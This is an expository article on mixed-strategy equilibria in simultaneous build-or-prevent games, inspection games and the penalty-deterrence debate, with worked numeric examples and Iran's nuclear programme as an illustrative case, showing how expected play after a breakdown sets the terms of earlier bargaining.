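# Mixed-strategy equilibria in simultaneous build-or-prevent games and their effect on earlier bargaining

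## What a build-or-prevent game is

A build-or-prevent game is a model of a dispute in which one side, the builder, chooses whether to build a weapon or other technology that would shift power its way, and the other side, the preventer, chooses whether to attack first to stop it. The preventer must choose without seeing what the builder has done. The model belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists and political scientists use such models to study preventive war and the deals two governments could reach beforehand.

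Iran's uranium programme is a current case. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but a 12-day bombing campaign, in which Israel and the United States both took part, began that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Inspectors also could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran had enriched that stock to 60 per cent before the bombing, short of the 90 per cent needed for a bomb, which it has long denied seeking, according to The Times of Israel's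 *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

Satellite pictures do not settle the matter either. In late November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reported that Iran was digging a hardened site into a mountain at Behjatabad unusually fast. The institute thought the site might be for missiles but could not rule out a nuclear purpose, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع*. Anyone in Washington or Jerusalem weighing another strike has to decide without knowing whether there is a bomb programme to hit.

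The real dispute is more complicated than the model. A second war began in February 2026, and although the heaviest fighting wound down in April, the two sides have not settled it. The Times of Israel reported that Iran also cites American threats against its nuclear sites as its reason for refusing to discuss inspections. Its secrecy is therefore partly a response to the danger of attack, whereas the simplest models take secrecy as given.

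### Four choices, and what "simultaneous" means

The builder can build or refrain, and the preventer can strike or hold, so there are four possible outcomes. If the builder builds and the preventer holds, the builder gains the new capability and power shifts. If the builder builds and the preventer strikes, the attack destroys or delays the programme and both sides bear the costs of fighting. If the builder refrains and the preventer holds, nothing changes. If the builder refrains and the preventer strikes, the result is a mistaken strike.

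Game theorists call two sides' moves simultaneous when each side must choose without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, uses the example of two prisoners in separate cells, each deciding whether to testify without knowing what the other is doing. The game would be the same if one of them had signed his statement the night before. Similarly, a government may order a secret plant two years before its rival's bombers take off. The moves are still simultaneous if the rival does not learn of the order, because the rival cannot base its decision on it, and the builder had to give the order without knowing whether the bombers would come.

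An inspector with full access would change the game by letting the preventer wait and strike only if it saw construction. In the model in Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014), peace prevails when the decision to invest in arms is perfectly transparent, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. When an investment can escape detection, a state may be tempted to present its new power as an accomplished fact, and its adversary, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

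### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome. This section uses a small crisis game from Slantchev to introduce the other terms. Two states each choose whether to escalate or back off, without seeing the other's choice. A state gets 1 if it escalates and the other backs off, 0 if both back off, −1 if it backs off while the other escalates, and −5 if both escalate, which means war.

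A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other side. If the opponent escalates, the best reply here is to back off, since −1 is better than −5. If the opponent backs off, the best reply is to escalate, since 1 is better than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The crisis game has two equilibria in which neither state randomizes, and in each of them one state escalates and the other backs off. Both states backing off is not an equilibrium, because either state could gain by escalating instead.

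An equilibrium need not be good for the players. In Slantchev's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners testify and serve 15 months each, although each would have served only 10 if both had kept quiet. They testify because it is each prisoner's best reply whatever the other does.

So far each player has made its choice for certain, which is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a choice made with stated probabilities, for instance "strike with probability one tenth, otherwise hold". To judge a choice when the other side is mixing, a player needs its expected payoff: multiply the payoff of each possible result by its probability, then add up. Slantchev points out that the crisis game has one more equilibrium, in mixed strategies, and his payoffs are enough to check it. Suppose each state escalates with probability one fifth. Then:

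- escalating is worth (0.2 × −5) + (0.8 × 1) = −0.2
- backing off is worth (0.2 × −1) + (0.8 × 0) = −0.2

Each state expects the same payoff from either choice, so neither can gain by changing its odds of escalating. There is a 4 per cent chance that both escalate and go to war, even though both regard war as the worst outcome.

The pure-strategy equilibria depend only on the ranking of the payoffs, so any numbers in the same order would give the same two. A mixed-strategy equilibrium also depends on the size of the differences between payoffs. If war costs each state 10 instead of 5, the equilibrium probability of escalation falls from one fifth to one tenth. This matters a good deal for build-or-prevent games, which often have no pure-strategy equilibrium.

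### Why a deal should beat a fight

The standard account of bargaining before a war, Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the fact that fighting wastes resources. Suppose two states dispute $100. Each can go to war at a cost of $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth (0.5 × $100) − $20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better for both than fighting. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, then both prefer any peaceful split that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of that range is the sum of the two costs, however strong or weak A is. This result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own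 sake, and that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they wish. A government's belief that a war was worth its cost therefore does not explain the war, because it leaves open why the two sides did not find one of the deals that both would have preferred.

Fearon has two main answers. One is that states have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence than Russia, and sharing it might have led Russia to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia defeat it.

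The other answer is that the sides may be unable to commit themselves. Fearon's illustration is a pair of gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Each would like best of all to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can make a believable promise not to. No one in this story is misinformed about anything. He traces preventive war to the same inability, since what a declining state fears is that its rival, once stronger, will no longer honour the terms it accepts today. (He also allows for prizes that the sides cannot divide, such as a throne, but finds this less convincing, because governments can usually add money or concessions on some other issue.)

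*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal literature, distinguishes preventive war, which aims to stop an adverse shift in the balance of power, from preemptive war, which aims to forestall an immediate attack. The strike in a build-or-prevent game is preventive. Both of Fearon's difficulties, private information and the inability to commit, can arise in such a game because the preventer cannot observe what the builder does. Once the builder has decided, it knows whether it has built and the preventer does not. Before then, it can promise not to build, but the promise may be worth very little if nobody can check it. Which difficulty dominates depends largely on whether the talks take place before or after the builder decides.

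### Talks before the hidden choice, or after it

Suppose the two sides bargain first. If they fail to agree, the builder makes its hidden choice and the preventer decides whether to strike. Analysts solve a game like this by backward induction, working out the last stage first and then using the result to solve the stage before it. For example, suppose one state in the $100 dispute makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, with war if the other refuses. The responder decides last and will accept anything better than the $30 it expects from war. The proposer knows this, so it offers slightly more than $30 and keeps almost $70.

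When talks come first, the build-or-prevent game is the last stage. Neither side sees the other's move, so there is no final mover to start from, and the analyst has to look for a Nash equilibrium of the whole stage. The expected payoffs in that equilibrium are the breakdown payoffs, the average each side gets if the talks fail. They serve the same purpose as the $30 above. In the simplest version, both sides are equally uncertain about what would happen after a breakdown and neither has private information, which removes one of Fearon's two difficulties.

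The game also depends on whether the parties can commit to an agreement. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish the case in which the parties can sign a binding peace agreement before either has a chance to attack from the case in which nobody can enforce one over the long term. A binding agreement is one that an outside power makes the parties keep, while a self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps only because doing so is in its interest. If an outside power can enforce a treaty that forbids building, signing it removes the hidden choice. Without enforcement, the builder has much the same temptation to build after signing, and the preventer has much the same doubt about whether the builder is doing so.

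In the other order, the hidden choice comes before the talks. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, study models of this type, in which two states invest in military capacity, then bargain, and go to war if the bargaining fails. The states start with no private information but create it themselves, because each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact level of arms, even though this risks war.

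Backward induction is harder to apply here. The preventer enters the talks without knowing whether the builder is armed, so it has to form a belief based on how often builders of this kind would build and on what the builder demands in the talks. The analyst therefore has to solve the building and the bargaining together. Peace may also be less likely, because the builder is hiding its strength. According to Baliga and Sjöström, when two sides are unsure only of each other's costs of fighting, and striking first brings no advantage, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to military strength that both will accept. When military strength is private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even with binding treaties. A strong state will not settle without a larger share, and a weak state would also claim to be strong unless the claim carried some risk of war.

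Iran has now moved into this second situation. It would enter new talks knowing what it has already done with its uranium since June 2025, while the other side would have to guess. A treaty about a weapon nobody yet knows how to make would fit the talks-first order. Long disputes can switch back and forth between the two orders, which is one reason to be careful when matching a crisis to a model.

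### What proofs, experiments and cases can establish

A proof can establish that players must mix whenever their payoffs have a certain pattern, and with what probabilities. No observation can overturn this result, because it follows from the model's assumptions. It does not establish whether any actual government has such payoffs or reasons about them as the model requires.

Laboratory experiments can test part of the theory. An experimenter can fix the payoffs, conceal the moves, let people play many times, and compare the calculated odds with how often they build or strike. But the subjects are ordinary volunteers playing for modest sums, and a cabinet deciding whether to bomb a neighbour may strike more or less often than they do.

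Historical cases come closest to the decisions that matter. They can show whether leaders faced a hidden programme, what they believed about it, and which deals they sought. But they are poor evidence about probabilities, because the record of an attack could look the same whether the government had been certain to strike or had only one chance in ten of doing so.

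## Why no pair of certain choices is stable, and how the odds are set

Slantchev's crisis game has two equilibria in pure strategies, but a build-or-prevent game often has none. An example with five positive numbers shows why. Building the weapon lowers the builder's payoff by *k*, and having it raises that payoff by *g*. If the builder gets the weapon, the preventer loses *L*. A strike lowers the preventer's payoff by *c* and does damage *d* to the builder. The table, made for this text as an illustration, gives the builder's payoff first and the preventer's second. The numbers used with it below are invented.

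| | Preventer holds | Preventer strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Builder refrains | 0, 0 | −*d*, −*c* |
| Builder builds | *g* − *k*, −*L* | −*k* − *d*, −*c* |

The table is based on the assumptions that a strike always stops the weapon and that each side's losses from a strike are the same whether or not there was anything to destroy. Refraining from building therefore does not reduce the potential builder's losses if it is struck.

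### The best-reply cycle

Suppose that *g* exceeds *k*, so the weapon is worth building if the preventer holds, and that *L* exceeds *c*, so the preventer would rather strike than let the weapon appear. If the builder refrains and the preventer holds, the builder does better by building, because *g* − *k* is more than 0. If the builder builds and the preventer holds, the preventer does better by striking, because it then loses *c* instead of *L*. If the builder builds and the preventer strikes, the builder does better by refraining, because it suffers *d* either way and also loses *k* by building. If the builder refrains and the preventer strikes, the preventer does better by holding, because it loses *c* by striking and prevents nothing. Each of the four pairs of certain choices gives one side a reason to switch, so none of them is a Nash equilibrium.

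The same loop turns up in a more elaborate game by Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, in *Deterrence games and the disruption of information*, a paper first circulated in 2020. Their "Retaliator" receives an unreliable intelligence report on whether an "Underminer", who might be a potential bomb builder, has secretly made a threatening move. If the Retaliator never attacked, whatever the report, the Underminer would always make the move, and attacking would then be better. If the Retaliator always attacked, the Underminer would never make the move, and attacking would be pointless. (For some payoffs their game does have a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which the Retaliator attacks exactly when the report is alarming. It requires that some Underminers can jam the intelligence and others cannot.)

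### The odds that stop the cycle

Let *p* be the probability that the builder builds and *s* the probability that the preventer strikes. A player mixes only if its two choices are equally good, which gives one indifference condition for each side.

For the preventer, a strike is worth −*c* whether or not the builder has built. Holding is worth −*L* if the builder has built and 0 if it has not. If the builder has built with probability *p*, holding is worth −*pL* on average, so striking and holding are worth the same when *p* = *c*/*L*.

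If the builder refrains, its expected payoff is −*sd*, where *s* is the probability of a strike and *d* is the damage from one. Building costs *k* for certain, brings the same expected damage, and yields *g* if no strike comes, so its expected payoff is (1 − *s*)*g* − *k* − *sd*. When the two payoffs are equal, the expected damage cancels out, leaving (1 − *s*)*g* = *k*, or *s* = 1 − *k*/*g*.

Rasmusen (2005) calls this the payoff-equating method in the textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*. No other odds would be stable. If the builder built more often than *c*/*L*, the preventer would strike for certain, and the builder would then stop building. If the builder built less often, the preventer would hold for certain, and the builder would then always build. The same argument rules out any other value of *s*.

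Take *g* = 10, *k* = 2, *d* = 5, *L* = 20 and *c* = 6. The builder then builds with probability 6/20 = 0.3, and the preventer strikes with probability 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The expected payoffs confirm that neither side can gain by changing its odds:

- refraining is worth 0.8 × −5 = −4 to the builder
- building is worth (0.2 × 8) + (0.8 × −7) = −4 to the builder
- striking is worth −6 to the preventer
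- holding is worth 0.3 × −20 = −6 to the preventer

Neither side sees the other's move, so the probability of each outcome is the product of the two probabilities.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Builder refrains, preventer holds | 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% |
| Builder refrains, preventer strikes | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% |
| Builder builds, preventer holds | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% |
| Builder builds, preventer strikes | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% |

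The most likely outcome by far is an attack on a builder that has built nothing, and 70 per cent of all strikes are mistaken. The preventer knows that it will probably hit an empty site, but striking is still reasonable because a weapon would reduce its payoff by 20 and a strike by only 6. It is willing to attack whenever it thinks the probability of a weapon is above 30 per cent, so *c*/*L* is also the threshold of belief for an attack.

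The preventer gets −6, no better than if it attacked for certain. The builder gets −4, the same as if it never built and suffered the strikes anyway. The option to build is therefore worth nothing to the builder, and the suspicion that comes with it lowers the builder's payoff by 4. Each side would get 0 if both could rely on the builder to refrain and the preventer to hold, which makes an earlier deal attractive.

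### Why each side's payoffs move only the other side's odds

The formula for *p* contains only the preventer's payoffs, and the formula for *s* contains only the builder's. Counterintuitively, a government that wants a weapon more therefore does not build it more often. In this game, only a higher risk of attack can keep such a government from building for certain, so strikes must become more frequent until it is indifferent again. The preventer's payoffs are unchanged, so the odds of building that leave the preventer indifferent are the same as before.

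The next table changes one number at a time. Its last column is the chance that the builder ends up with a weapon.

| Change | Builds | Strikes | Builder's payoff | Preventer's payoff | Weapon survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.80 | −4 | −6 | 6% |
| *g* from 10 to 20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −4.5 | −6 | 3% |
| *k* from 2 to 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −3 | −6 | 12% |
| *d* from 5 to 10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −8 | −6 | 6% |
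| *L* from 20 to 40 | 0.15 | 0.80 | −4 | −6 | 3% |
| *c* from 6 to 12 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −4 | −12 | 12% |

Doubling the value of the weapon, *g*, leaves the builder worse off. The rival strikes more often, which keeps the builder's expected gain from the weapon, (1 − *s*)*g*, equal to the cost of building but increases the expected damage from strikes. As *g* rises without limit, *s* approaches 1 and the builder's payoff approaches −5, the damage from an attack that is certain to happen. The builder would therefore prefer its rival to underestimate the weapon's value.

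Export controls meant to stop a programme by raising *k*, the cost of building, do not change how often the builder builds. If *k* doubles, the preventer strikes less often and the chance that a weapon survives doubles to 12 per cent. The builder ends up better off, and the preventer no better or worse off. Heavier bombing does not change how often the builder builds or the preventer strikes, because in this table a strike does the builder the same harm whether or not it has built.

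These comparisons are between equilibria, and they depend on both sides knowing that the payoffs have changed. Rasmusen (1992), in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky*, makes both points with an American football team that can pass the ball or run with it. Suppose the team's captain becomes jealous of the players who catch his passes and so enjoys passing less. If the defence knows this, he still passes with probability 4/15, but the defence guards against the run more often. If the defence instead thinks he is equally likely to be jealous or not, a jealous captain never passes and a captain who is not jealous passes with probability 8/15, so the average is again 4/15. A player's own payoffs therefore do affect its choice when its opponent cannot see them. If the builder in the example secretly came to value the weapon at 11 while the preventer still struck with probability 0.8, building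 would be worth −3.8 and refraining −4, so it would build for certain.

### Inspectors, speeding drivers and the argument over penalties

Game theorists studied this structure as an inspection game long before anyone applied it to preventive war. An inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following rules he is tempted to break. *Inspection games*, a handbook survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), traces the field to the analysis of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. An early example is a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum by Melvin Dresher on how to spread a fixed number of inspections over more periods than there are inspections when the other side can count the visits.

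Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a general version of Dresher's problem. The smallest interesting case has two periods, one inspection and one planned violation. The violator gains 1 if he succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches him. If the inspector always came in the same period, the violator could safely act in the other. In equilibrium, each acts in the first period with probability one third. Von Stengel also allows several violations with different rewards, such as thefts of nuclear material in which the last one completes a bomb. If the penalty for each theft is proportional to its reward, the inspector's probability of inspecting depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, so he need not know how much has already been stolen.

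An inspection that finds nothing normally leaves an honest plant unharmed, while a mistaken strike does the full damage *d*. The innocent party can therefore fare very differently in the two games even when the odds are identical.

The claim that changing a player's payoffs changes only its opponent's odds became controversial when Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, applied it to crime. He begins by comparing going out without an umbrella with breaking the speed limit. Unlike the chance of rain, which does not depend on who goes out, the chance of meeting a police patrol depends on how many people speed, because the police prefer to patrol when drivers break the law and to save the effort when they do not. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a thinking opponent's behavior as a chance event like rain.

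His police and drivers go through the same cycle as the preventer and builder, and putting the payoffs of the first table into his formulas gives the same *p* and *s*. He concludes that a heavier fine reduces patrols but not speeding. Drivers may slow down at first, but the police then have less to do and patrol less, until speeding returns to its old level. Rewarding people for keeping the law has the same result. He argues that anyone who wants less crime should instead change the payoffs of the police. He extends the argument to economic sanctions. If the threatened penalty outweighs what the target gains by misbehaving, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, and a heavier penalty does not change how often the target misbehaves. If the penalty does not outweigh the gain, the target always misbehaves and nobody imposes the penalty.

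In a build-or-prevent game, the equivalent of the fine is extra damage that falls only on a builder caught building. If a strike on a real programme does 10 more damage than a strike on an empty site, the probability of a strike falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the builder's payoff rises from −4 to −2. The builder still builds with probability 0.3.

Tsebelis offers thin evidence. He cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that punishment deters, and he reads this as indirect support. But poor data would produce the same finding even if penalties worked well. He also states that any two-player game without a pure-strategy equilibrium has exactly one mixed equilibrium. This is true when each player has two choices, but it can fail in larger games. Suppose two players each choose one of two rooms and earn nothing unless they choose the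 same one. If each room holds a game with its own best-reply cycle, there is a separate equilibrium for each room.

Another criticism, made by Bianco in the exchange *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), is that police and public meet repeatedly, so the model should be a repeated game. Build-or-prevent games may involve too little repetition for Tsebelis's account of how the odds settle. He has drivers and police each adjust to what the other did last time, which is plausible on a road with thousands of cars. Two governments may face the decision only once, and would then have to reach the same odds by reasoning alone.

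Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, accept the algebra but find that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. They find that even with simultaneous moves, it holds only for small changes in payoffs and only when the policy choices are discrete. A large enough change ends the cycle, because the builder stops building if *k* rises above *g*.

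The result depends just as much on the choices being all-or-nothing. Suppose the preventer can choose the scale of its attack, *x*, anywhere between 0 and 1, where *x* is also the chance of destroying the weapon. Damage to the builder rises in proportion to *x*, and the cost to the preventer is 6*x*², so a full attack still costs 6. The builder is indifferent when *x* = 0.8, for the same reason as before. Increasing the scale slightly now brings the preventer a benefit of *pL* per unit, at an extra cost of 12*x* per unit, so the preventer chooses 0.8 only if *p* = 0.48. If the weapon's value doubles to 20, the scale of attack rises to 0.9 and *p* rises to 0.54, so the builder's own payoffs now affect how often it builds. Real air campaigns come in many sizes, so the strict result that these payoffs have no effect on building depends a good deal on the two-by-two table.

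Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied with two more models, one in which neither side knows the other's payoffs exactly and one with more than two choices, and reached his earlier conclusion in both. *Does Punishment Matter?*, a revision of his game that draws mainly on British research, disagrees with him, finding that severity may affect offending, though less dependably than rewards for keeping the law. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a paper on tax evasion, calls his result misleading because the players' payoffs are not independent of each other. This last objection applies fairly strongly to weapons, because a more powerful weapon is usually worth more to the side that has it and more dangerous to its rival, so *g* and *L* tend to rise together. If both double in the example, the builder builds with probability 0.15 instead of 0.3, and the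 preventer strikes with probability 0.9.

### When the cycle disappears

If a strike would hurt the preventer more than the weapon would, the preventer holds whatever the builder does. With *c* = 25, the builder builds for certain and gets 8, while the preventer gets −20. If the weapon is not worth building, the builder refrains, the preventer has no reason to attack, and both get 0. Neither player mixes in either case, but the first is very bad for the preventer even though it involves no mistaken strikes.

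The cycle also breaks if a builder that expects an attack would rather be armed when it comes. This can happen because strikes are unreliable. If a strike fails to stop the weapon one time in ten, the equilibrium is still mixed, but both sides act more often and are worse off. The builder builds a third of the time and the preventer strikes 89 per cent of the time. If a strike fails one time in four, building costs 2 and still yields an expected 2.5 under attack, so the builder should build even if it is sure of being attacked. The preventer should then strike for certain, since its expected loss is 11 if it attacks (6 for the strike plus a one-in-four chance of losing 20) and 20 if it does nothing. War is therefore certain, in a pure-strategy equilibrium with no mistaken strikes. In the example the dividing line is a failure rate of *k*/*g*, or one in five, so the cheaper a programme is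 relative to its value, the more reliable strikes must be to discourage it.

The cycle also disappears if the preventer can see the builder's choice before acting, as in Debs and Monteiro's case of transparent investment. The builder then expects −7 if it builds, because the preventer will strike, and 0 if it doesn't, so it doesn't build. This counts against Tsebelis's remark that his odds still hold when the players move in turn, as when one country breaks a rule and another then decides whether to punish it. If the second country would see the violation and prefer to punish it, the first will not break the rule.

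### Announcing the odds in advance

A preventer that cannot see the builder's choice may still be able to move first by publicly committing to a probability of striking. Suppose it uses a roulette wheel that gives a 0.8 probability of a strike, and the builder believes it will abide by the result. The builder is then indifferent between building and refraining. If the builder refrains, the preventer's expected payoff is 0.8 × −6 = −4.8, better than the −6 it gets without commitment.

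If the preventer announced odds below 0.8, the builder would build for certain, and the preventer's payoff would drop to −8.8 or worse. The preventer also doesn't have to rely on the builder's goodwill. At announced odds of 0.81, refraining is worth −4.05 to the builder and building −4.15. This gives the builder a definite reason to refrain and lowers the preventer's payoff by only 0.06.

Inspection theorists call this inspector leadership. Von Stengel traces it to Michael Maschler, who assumed in 1966 that an indifferent inspectee would do what suits the inspector. Maschler also noted that slightly higher odds of inspection would bring almost the same gain without that assumption. In von Stengel's version, the inspector announces the odds he would have used anyway, and the inspectee obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. The inspector gains, while the inspectee's payoff does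 not change. The same happens in the example, where the builder gets −4 with or without the announcement.

This is probably a better model of real inspections than the game in which both sides mix. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, start from the fact that inspectors tell the inspected party what procedures they will use, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions it will comply. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter, observes that in practice inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases, which is hard to reconcile with an equilibrium in which they regularly cheat.

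A preventer's commitment to random attacks is much harder to believe. If the announcement works, the builder never builds, so every strike would be a mistake. When the wheel came up "strike", the government would know that there was nothing to destroy and could save 6 by ignoring the result. An inspector faces the same temptation, and von Stengel notes that an inspector without the power to commit would not inspect someone he expected to comply. But an inspector who keeps his word only wastes a visit, whereas the government would have to start a war against a country it believes to be innocent, so the builder has good reason to doubt that it would.

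## How expected play after a breakdown sets the terms of an earlier deal

Suppose the two sides can negotiate before the builder makes its hidden choice. Under the proposed binding deal, the preventer pays the builder an amount *x*, the builder refrains in a way the preventer can verify, and the preventer holds. If *x* is in the same units as the payoffs, the deal gives the builder *x* and the preventer −*x*.

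With the same numbers as before (*g* = 10, *k* = 2, *d* = 5, *L* = 20 and *c* = 6), the breakdown payoffs are −4 for the builder and −6 for the preventer. The builder prefers a deal to a breakdown if it receives more than −4, and the preventer does if it gives up less than 6, so both prefer any deal with *x* between −4 and 6. (A negative *x* means that the builder pays the preventer, as a weak state might pay tribute to avoid an attack.) A deal raises the joint payoff from −10 to 0, a surplus of 10.

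Where *x* falls in this range depends on how the sides bargain. If the preventer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can demand almost 4 from the builder. If the builder makes the offer instead, it can demand almost 6 from the preventer. The right to make the offer is therefore worth almost the whole surplus of 10.

When neither side has that advantage, a natural guess is that they split the surplus equally. Each then gains 5 compared with a breakdown, which gives *x* = 1. In general, the builder's breakdown payoff is −*d*(1 − *k*/*g*), the damage from a strike times the probability of one, and the preventer's is −*c*. The equal split is halfway between the two limits:

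*x* = [*c* − *d*(1 − *k*/*g*)] / 2

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave the classic justification for this kind of split. It assumes two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of what the other wants. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, here (*x* + 4)(6 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 1. Real governments differ in skill and patience, so the equal split is better as a benchmark for comparing situations than as a forecast of any particular treaty.

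### How the price of restraint responds to the payoffs

The next table changes one number at a time, as before. The two middle columns give the limits of the range, which are also the results when the preventer makes the final offer and when the builder does.

| Change | Lowest *x* | Highest *x* | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 6 | 1 |
| *L* from 20 to 40 | −4 | 6 | 1 |
| *g* from 10 to 20 | −4.5 | 6 | 0.75 |
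| *k* from 2 to 4 | −3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| *d* from 5 to 10 | −8 | 6 | −1 |
| *c* from 6 to 12 | −4 | 12 | 4 |
| *c* from 6 to 25 | 8 | 20 | 14 |

Doubling *L*, the harm the weapon would do to the preventer, does not change the price of a promise of restraint. The preventer would never pay more than 6 to avoid a breakdown, because it can strike instead and lose only 6, since a strike always works in this model. It also expects to lose 6 if it holds, because the builder builds half as often when *L* doubles, which keeps the preventer indifferent between striking and holding.

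This result depends on how well strikes work. If a strike fails one time in ten, both sides still mix, and *L* still drops out. If it fails one time in four, the cycle disappears and the preventer expects to lose 6 plus a quarter of *L*. The equal split is then 3.25 with *L* = 20 and 5.75 with *L* = 40, so a government that doubts its strikes will succeed should pay more for a deal when it fears a larger loss.

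Doubling *g*, the value of the weapon to the builder, lowers the price the builder gets for giving it up from 1 to 0.75. When the weapon is worth more, the other side must strike more often after a breakdown to keep the builder indifferent between building and not building. This raises the builder's expected damage from 4 to 4.5, and with an equal split the price falls by half of that increase. Sellers, by contrast, are usually advised to appear attached to what they are selling.

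Export controls that double the cost of the programme, *k*, from 2 to 4 raise the price of a deal to 1.5, because the builder faces fewer strikes after a breakdown. As *k* approaches 10, strikes almost disappear and the price approaches 3. The preventer still pays because it would expect to lose 6 after a breakdown. Once *k* exceeds 10, the weapon is not worth building, both breakdown payoffs are 0, and the preventer pays nothing. Controls that fall just short of that threshold therefore leave the preventer paying more than it would with no controls.

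**The damage from a strike.** Each extra unit of *d* lowers the builder's equal-split payment by 0.4 but doesn't change the odds after a breakdown. At *d* = 7.5 the builder receives nothing for refraining, and at *d* = 10 it pays 1 to avoid a strike.

Damage that falls only on a builder caught building has the opposite effect. Adding 10 of this damage raises the builder's breakdown payoff to −2 and the price to 2. A preventer that can spare a builder who isn't building therefore gets worse terms than one whose attack does the same harm either way, which gives preventers an unfortunate incentive to make their attacks less selective.

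Each extra unit of *c*, the preventer's cost of striking, raises the equal-split price by half a unit, because the preventer would lose one more unit in a breakdown. The price approaches 8 as *c* approaches 20, the value of *L*. When *c* is just below 20, the builder would build almost every time, but the preventer would still strike with probability 0.8.

Above 20, the preventer never strikes. Its own breakdown payoff hardly changes, because it was about to lose 20 anyway, but the builder's jumps from −4 to 8. Half of that jump of 12 goes into the price, which rises from 8 to 14. (When *c* is exactly 20, any strike probability from 0 to 0.8 is part of an equilibrium, and the equal split can be anything from 8 to 14.)

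Past the jump, the preventer's cost of striking drops out of the formula, which becomes *x* = (*L* + *g* − *k*)/2. A preventer that fears the weapon more pays more, and a builder that wants it more is paid more. These results match intuition, unlike those in the game with mixing, because the other side's odds do not shift to offset the change in payoffs.

In the example, the best agreement is always for the builder to refrain, but a smaller *L* can change this. If *L* were 7, a weapon would be worth 8 to the builder after its costs and would harm the preventer by only 7. The best agreement would then let the builder build and compensate the preventer. If the two sides split the larger surplus of 11 equally, the builder would pay 6.5. *L* thus affects which kind of treaty is best even where it does not affect the payment for restraint.

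### Why the sides still agree

The outcome after a breakdown is uncertain, but this does not prevent agreement. Neither side has private information during the talks, so both can calculate the same expected payoffs from a breakdown, and they bargain as they would if those payoffs were certain.

As long as the best-reply cycle exists, the surplus from the deal is *c* + *d*(1 − *k*/*g*), which is always positive. A change in the payoffs therefore moves the limits of the range of acceptable deals but never closes it. The odds of building and striking after a breakdown determine the terms, but the sides still agree with probability 1, so they never actually randomize. The treaty itself shows no trace of randomization, so a record of peaceful settlements is not evidence against mixing after a breakdown.

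Agreement can still fail if the bargaining procedure is bad. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) note that the outcome is efficient when both sides are fully informed and only one can commit to an offer, but bargaining can fail when both can commit. They quote Thomas Schelling's example of two people haggling over a house by letter. Each wants to make the first firm offer, but each may sign a letter before the other's arrives, and there is no sale if the two letters are incompatible.

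In the example, the preventer's leader might swear publicly to pay nothing while the builder's leader swears to accept no less than 3. The talks then fail, although both would have preferred *x* = 1. In a model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, which Baliga and Sjöström summarize, both sides make the largest demand they can if commitments are easy to make and almost always hold. They then almost never agree, even though neither has private information. The same would happen if war were certain after a breakdown, so the danger comes from the talks themselves and not from the mixing that follows.

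### Nash's theory of threats

So far each side has expected the other to act in its own interest after a breakdown. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory of bargaining to situations in which threats play a role. Each side first chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, possibly at random with stated probabilities. The two threats determine the breakdown payoffs, and the sides then divide the surplus as in his earlier theory. If they fail to agree, both must carry out their threats. (An earlier version written for the RAND Corporation, Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, reaches the solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiations.)

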